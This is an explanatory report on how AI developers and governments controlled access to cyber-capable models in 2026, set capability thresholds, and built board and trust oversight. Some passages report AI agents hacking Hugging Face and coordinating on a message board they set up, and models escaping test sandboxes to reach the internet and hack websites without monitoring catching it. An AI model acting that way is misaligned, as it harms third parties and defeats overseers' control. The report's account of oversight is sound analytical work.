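Governments had little formal role in the first decisions. Anthropic had discussed Mythos Preview with US officials, but it presented Glasswing as its own initiative.

In June the US government started deciding who could have access to a model. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks after the export-control order, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept its restrictions on Fable 5. Officials therefore allowed Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the main question is who uses a model, because a few known organisations may use a dangerous model more safely than the public would use a filtered one.

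The government also attached conditions when it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if the company failed to do so. Around the same time, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly complained that the process wasn't optimal.

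In August, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because its own safety framework called for stronger safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The US government was then among the first testers to get access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

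Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top level of its programme, "in collaboration with the US government", though it is unclear how much weight officials' views carry. This presumably applies to a European bank or an Indian power company as well as to American applicants. Other governments have mostly had to react to what the companies and Washington decided. India's securities regulator set up a task force on the risks from tools like Mythos, and some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to shut off access as a "kill switch".

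### Where the control runs out

All these controls depend on the model staying on computers the developer controls. A thief who copied the weights would have a model without identity checks, outside filters or monitoring, and could train away its refusals. Shevlane therefore counted strong defences against theft as part of structured access. For Astra, OpenAI isolated its development systems more strictly and encrypted the saved versions of the model. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities more slowly by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Developers can make distillation harder by limiting how many questions each customer may ask, but they can't rule it out while they sell access to the model.

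A developer also can't control access to a model that somebody else has published. When Anthropic investigated the report that led to the June order, it found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Restricting Fable therefore did little to keep that ability from anyone. The vulnerabilities were fairly simple, so the comparison doesn't show that open-weight models could match Mythos at its best. But if one does, people will be able to download it without applying for access.

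Withholding a model seems to delay the spread of its abilities by months rather than years. Anthropic warned in April that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, and four months later OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity abilities in its own restricted model, Astra. Anthropic's cheaper models have been catching up too. In the company's own tests, Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known vulnerabilities with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 rediscovered 78.3%. The delay may still be very useful if defenders use it to patch vulnerabilities. After that, protection depends mostly on safeguards that every developer with a comparable model would have to maintain.

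Customer tiers also do nothing about what happens inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was still investigating how its own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Two employees described how the agents had set up a message board to share vulnerabilities they found. Checking customers' passports would not have prevented this, but the kind of control OpenAI adopted for Astra might help. Astra had to pass a test of its behaviour before staff could use it, and the company monitors it throughout its internal work. Internal models also matter because they can speed up the building of the next ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a METR estimate that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, based on a model more advanced than any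 Anthropic had released.

Even where the controls work, a private company chooses who benefits. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Glasswing at first had no Indian members, although Indian companies maintain software used worldwide. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) says that an Indian trade body reportedly wrote to Anthropic to make this point, and that the June expansion did include India. Anthropic didn't name the Indian recipients, just as OpenAI declined to name Astra's first testers. The criteria published in October are a real improvement on an invitation list, but applicants can meet them and still be turned down, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies apply them fairly.

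Shevlane expected the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers. He replied in part that publishing a model doesn't distribute power as widely as people assume. Everyone can use the model but has no say in how others use it, and those who already have money, data or legal authority may gain the most. This is a good argument against treating open weights as the democratic option, but it doesn't show that developers should choose the users. To address that problem, he suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access and leave developers to apply them, much as the law sets a drinking age and shops enforce it. At present, Anthropic and OpenAI apply standards that they mostly write themselves.

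## How do capability thresholds decide whether a model is trained or released?

Safety frameworks are meant to help a company decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), described the original idea as a set of "if-then" commitments. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. A company writes these commitments down before it has a finished model and a launch date.

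In the first RSP, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic still calls one set of protections "ASL-3", but it no longer lists the controls future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever assesses the argument.

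### From a threat to a published decision

A framework starts with the threats it covers. Anthropic names four in version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| Threat | What a model would have to be able to do | Anthropic's latest judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use one | Its top models have this ability |
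| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Not crossed |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Risk is low |
| Automated research | Replace the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Not crossed, though outsiders dispute this |

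Cyberattacks are not on the list, even though Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of them. The company reserves the RSP for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

Each threshold needs a point of comparison. For new weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates, working on one at least as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic compares what the team could do using the model with what it could do using only the best AI of 2023. Without a fixed date, a company could always argue that its new model added only a little to the previous one.

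Anthropic has to test what a model can do. Early versions of the RSP required new tests whenever a model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests also had to leave a sixfold margin, so that a model could grow considerably before the next round without reaching the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, which it said nobody could estimate with confidence. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists some lapses from the policy's first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

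Tests of whether Mythos 5.2 could help develop new biological weapons show how much interpretation the results now need. Expert teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. In a task on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of its ideas. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have changed the decision.

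Each threshold has matching safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better ones. These include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the weights. For the other thresholds, the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry have controls that would stop even a developer's chief executive from misusing a model. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for problems, and run ambitious security projects, but it doesn't promise to meet the industry standard alone.

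Anthropic's experts write up the evidence in a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to go ahead, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models.

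### What the risk reports add

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover every public model, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text, so the company would find it hard to hide a serious omission from its staff.

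The format grew out of a trial run in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would take harmful actions on their own initiative. They found the risk very low but not fully negligible, and published their report alongside reviews by colleagues and by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The first regular report followed in February 2026 and the second in August.

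The August report revealed much that Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to disclose. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against biological weapons, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap shows that a company can correctly decide a model needs a safeguard and still fail to apply it everywhere.

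The disclosures also help critics test the company's reasoning. Anthropic argued, as part of its case on misalignment, that its monitoring would probably detect serious trouble. Mowshowitz replied that models had mistakenly been able to reach the internet in 141,006 test runs, and had hacked real websites in three of them. The company found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. GovAI considers the risk reports valuable for transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

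Outside review could help with that, but the RSP requires it only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't properly assess the conclusions. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. The trust can also request a review, but had not done so by August. In a full review, the reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see a nearly unredacted report and may publish their disagreements, but not confidential information.

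Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In February it set a goal of building an internal system at least as good at getting past its weapons classifiers as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of doing this by January 1, 2027, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on October 6. Outsiders can check a goal this specific, but Anthropic chooses the goals and can change them.

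### Where the gate stands

A threshold can restrict training, use inside the company, or release. In May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its current policy requires a delay only under certain conditions, which depend mainly on what competitors do.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply their capability thresholds at different points. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

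| | Thresholds | Who decides | Where the gate stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four threats, each with a described ability | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They approve development and deployment case by case |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
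| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Governance bodies inside the company | Before release, and before large-scale internal use for AI research |

OpenAI's arrangement is the clearest about how thresholds apply during development. In August, a threshold slowed the development of Astra, a rare case of one affecting a model before it was finished.

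Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), but outsiders may not learn of a model until much later. Once the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff can use the model in the meantime. The August report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff were already using it, but Anthropic didn't plan to release it, so a check at release would never have applied.

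The law doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with state and European rules. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### ASL-3 and the "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that safety evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

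Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution and released the model, without having established that the model had crossed it. The threshold therefore changed how Anthropic released Opus 4, rather than whether it did. The company says it developed better classifiers because it had to meet the safeguard requirements, and that other companies have since introduced similar ones.

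But Anthropic also changed some of the requirements as it approached the threshold. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give early warning. Obsolete found that the policy in force in May 2025 had high-level thresholds for ASL-4 but no such tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. About a week before the release, Anthropic had also dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued that a trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely than theft by an employee to give large numbers of people help with weapons. Anthropic may be right, but it can expect some suspicion for changing a standard just before it had to meet it.

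By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that fixed thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a test of biological knowledge doesn't show that someone could make a weapon, which also takes laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the results come in.

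This uncertainty hurt Anthropic's original plan more than its day-to-day safety work. Inside the company, uncertainty was reason enough to add a safeguard. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, and being unable to rule out a capability is a much weaker argument for a new law than showing that a model has it.

The company had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said such judgments were becoming harder to make and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

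### Two years of progress in one

The threshold for automated AI research includes numbers, which should make it less ambiguous. The fear is that AI will help build better AI, which will then speed up research even more. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, estimating that progress could speed up by a factor of two to 20. Developers would then have much less time to test one model before it was helping to build the next.

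Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which means that progress is at double its normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the change, and the trend looks likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in one normal year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. In a year at double speed, it therefore grows about 81-fold, rather than 18-fold (2 × 9).

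| | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× |
| A doubled year, with both speeding up | 9× | 9× | 81× |
| A doubled year, with only efficiency speeding up | 3× | 27× | 81× |

The bottom row is probably closer to what automated research would look like, because AI can improve a training method much faster than anyone can build a data centre. A 27-fold efficiency gain is three normal years of progress (3 × 3 × 3). So if computing power keeps growing as before, AI has to triple the rate of progress in methods to double the overall rate.

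Making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double the speed of progress, because they may still have to wait for experiments to run or find that the easy improvements have already been made. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, records a productivity gain of about four times, which Anthropic said did not mean that progress was four times as fast.

To apply the threshold, a company needs one measure of ability that works across several generations of models. Anthropic uses an index that combines the results of many tests, some of them private. The index has to include unreleased models, because public ones can be months behind. The company also needs a normal rate of progress to compare with. The RSP uses whichever is faster, the rate the company would have expected or the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations before AI contributed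 much to research. People can reasonably disagree about when that period ended.

Finding the cause is harder because the company has to separate the effect of AI from the effects of extra staff, computing power, new data and lucky discoveries. When Mythos Preview was well above the previous trend, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the identifiable gains to human research. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive.

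A simpler measure would be the share of work that AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, on one index, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. This figure could give an early warning, but it doesn't measure how much faster progress has become.

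### METR tries to measure it

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, though the review agreed with that conclusion. In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By then, its clearest tests could no longer measure improvements because the models already scored too high on them.

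Anthropic then gave METR unusually deep access for about 11 weeks. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and records of how progress had come about. It also interviewed about 15 people. Chan and Huamani say in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

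On November 5, METR published an estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

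The estimate is very close to the threshold, and its range of uncertainty extends well to either side. In the worked example, a pace of 1.9 would mean growth of about 65 times in a year (9 to the power of 1.9), with an interval from 27 times to about 470 times. That conversion assumes test scores track effective compute exactly, which they probably don't, but it shows how much a modest uncertainty about pace can matter.

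METR also had doubts about what the scores represented. The speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier work. Anthropic might also have underestimated its earlier progress, which would make the recent change look bigger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

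In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used what it had learned to assess the models of mid-July. It agreed that they had posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had denied this in August. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that the models seemed to have crossed the threshold.

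Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed. Mowshowitz thought METR's findings meant the company couldn't confidently say the model was below it. There is a case for Anthropic's position, since 1.9 is less than two and the RSP compares progress with the fastest earlier period, not the average one. But when the evidence is this uncertain, the decision depends on whether the company has to show that a model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't. In May 2025 Anthropic took the second approach.

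Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that publishing what caused the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He promised a report within weeks on where the company stood in relation to the RSP.

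### The incentive to stay below the line

A developer that declares a threshold crossed may have to pay for new safeguards, turn away customers, accept outside review or delay a model. The same developer usually chooses the tests and interprets the results. This can bias the decision even if nobody lies, because people can easily persuade themselves that the reassuring interpretation is right when the evidence is ambiguous and a launch is close.

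Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to be whether AI could "significantly help" dangerous groups. In May 2026 the company changed it to whether AI could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web points out that in August Anthropic said its models might give such groups significant help, but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, when it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI was merely keeping overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed down.

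Anthropic says it changed the wording to match more closely the dangers it had in mind. This is fairly convincing for automated research, because that threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, not steady progress. The change to the biology threshold is harder to judge from outside, because it made the threshold harder to meet when the company's models may already have met the old one.

Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't technically crossed one. Mythos Preview fits the second prediction, because Anthropic withheld it although the RSP did not require that. He thinks the company has mostly made good decisions about releases so far. But he argues that a commitment should hold even when the company has come to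 think it unnecessary, because that is the only time it affects what the company does.

The best reply to the worry about incentives is for a company to apply the safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, because it then gains little by refusing to say that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with ASL-3, and its report on Opus 4.6 followed the same logic. Anthropic's cooperation with METR was also partly precautionary, because it allowed outside scrutiny of the company's claims about automated research before the RSP required any.

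The reply works best when the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic says it introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but it warned in February that protections for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. The research institute RAND has described a level of security that could stop the most capable state hackers, and says that nobody can achieve it at present. If crossing a threshold required that level of security, a cautious company would have to stop, so it would have a much stronger reason to decide that its model was still below the threshold.

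Companies sometimes have an incentive to disclose that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI released Astra despite its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Customers can take such a rating as a sign that a model is very capable, and the company can still sell it through tiered access. Companies will probably be more candid about thresholds that restrict sales than about those that require them to stop development. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually decide whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough.

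## Can boards, trusts and employees stop a company's leaders?

A developer's executives usually decide whether its argument for safety is good enough. Inside the company, the board of directors has the most power to stop them. Under the standard arrangement, as Anthropic describes it in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive hires and manages everyone else.

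In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, directors can vote by majority to dismiss a chief executive at any time. They can also reserve particular decisions for themselves, such as whether to release a model above a certain level of ability. Most boards leave such decisions to executives. Directors work part-time and depend on the executives for most of what they know about the company. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in 2022, later said the board learned of the release on Twitter.

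Delaware law gives directors some reason to ask questions, because the state's courts expect them to make a good-faith effort to hear about the company's most important risks. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. An AI developer's directors would presumably face the same complaint if they had no way of hearing about dangerous capabilities. But only stockholders can bring such a suit, and they have to show bad faith, which is difficult.

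### What a public benefit corporation changes

Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary company, so directors have good reason to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which changes what their directors may consider. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

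In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because he offered so much more than the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

Directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to reach any particular decision. A board could weigh the danger of a model against the expected revenue, release the model, and comply with the law. In Delaware, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the board balanced these interests, and courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it. A member of the public harmed by the model couldn't sue on this ground. The legal form therefore protects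 directors who want to delay a model but doesn't require them to do so.

There is little precedent, because the public benefit corporations on the stock market before Anthropic, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were much smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly.

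### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

OpenAI seemed to have a much stronger check in 2023. It had started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the subsidiary but had no direct say in how the company was governed, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

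On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later the company announced his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. About 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. One of the directors, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also signed it. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, and the letter claimed that it had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft also had computing power and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff could credibly threaten to continue their work there. Many also had money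 at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors had few ways to win anyone over because they explained so little.

The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board can block a model's release than people sometimes assume. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Delaying a release for two months would also anger fewer people than dismissing a popular chief executive. But a board that can't make a dismissal last has less power in any other dispute with executives, because dismissal is what it can threaten when they ignore it.

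A later investigation concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI later wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they oversee charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was one. In October 2025 they allowed the for-profit business to become a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

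- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave stockholders' financial interests out of it.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
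- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to these arrangements.

The condition on safety decisions goes further than the law on public benefit corporations, which would let directors weigh profit against danger. The committee's power to halt a release is also unusually explicit. Both came from a negotiation with public officials, who can object if OpenAI tries to remove them, so these internal checks are partly the result of public policy.

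The committee's independence is less certain. When the new structure began, every member of the foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two foundation directors would not be on the company's board, but the two boards could still consist mostly of the same people. The committee also relies on OpenAI's staff for information. Its power over releases does little about incidents that start inside the company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

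### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic gave the power to choose directors to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would at first elect one of five directors, and eventually three. The trust can now appoint four of seven.

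The trust holds one of Anthropic's five classes of stock. Only Class A was for sale when the company went public on November 19, 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors |
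| A | Public investors, staff and founders | General stockholder matters, with one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each co-founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Four of the seven can therefore settle any general stockholder vote, including elections for the three board seats that the trust doesn't control.

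The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade its four directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. The trust also has no general power to block a model's release, so it would again have to act through the board.

In 2023 Anthropic said it didn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted the trust to make sure leaders had a reason to test future models carefully instead of always trying to be first to market. Directors chosen by the trust may well behave differently from directors chosen by investors, even if the trust never removes anyone, but that influence is hard to see from outside the company.

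### How the founders could remove the trust

Critics of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have mostly worried about who can abolish it. The original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but didn't publish the numbers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

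The 2026 filings addressed part of that complaint. Dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one co-founder can therefore block the dissolution, and outside investors can't force it on their own.

The trust is therefore fairly safe from investors who want faster profits, and from a chief executive whose co-founders disagree with him. It's much less safe if the founders are united. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagined a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, and told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that the founders and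 employees together could overrule the trust.

Those founders and employees have a large financial interest in the outcome. NPR put each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the combined holdings of the 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. If a delay took 10% off the share price, the employees would lose about $23 billion on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their incentive to avoid such a loss, though having more to give to good causes can also seem like a reason to keep the price up.

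Anthropic's trust will probably gain power as founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough have gone. At that point the board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But Anthropic expects very powerful AI soon, so the founders may still be in charge when the most important decisions arise.

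### What the trust does about particular models

The trust's one real veto over a model applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. That could be important, because a company under competitive pressure is likely to argue that its rivals' models are just as dangerous. But the executives write the case, and they can avoid the veto by arguing instead that the risk is low in absolute terms.

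In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an outside review. The trust can use this right without a confrontation, and an unfavourable public review would give the trust's directors grounds to act. Without such help, the trustees would struggle to challenge a technical judgement. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Of the original five trustees, only Paul Christiano was mainly an AI safety researcher, and he left in 2024.

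The board's safety and risk committee has a similar limitation, because neither of its members at the time of the October filing had made his career in AI. They were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience of large organisations, and Narasimhan knows an industry where companies must prove that a product is safe. The other companies that signed the White House accord will also have to decide how much expertise to look for in their board committees.

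Anthropic also uses an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. KSL explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board. The trust's power is supposed to make the board more independent, but it also exempts the company from a rule with the same purpose.

### Companies with a controlling owner

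Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind have no comparable body. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so he can replace any director who tries to overrule him. Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with Anthropic, where seven people share the founders' votes. An owner like Zuckerberg or Musk can stop a dangerous model without asking investors, but nobody inside the company can force him to.

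Meta's shareholders, for example, tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue.

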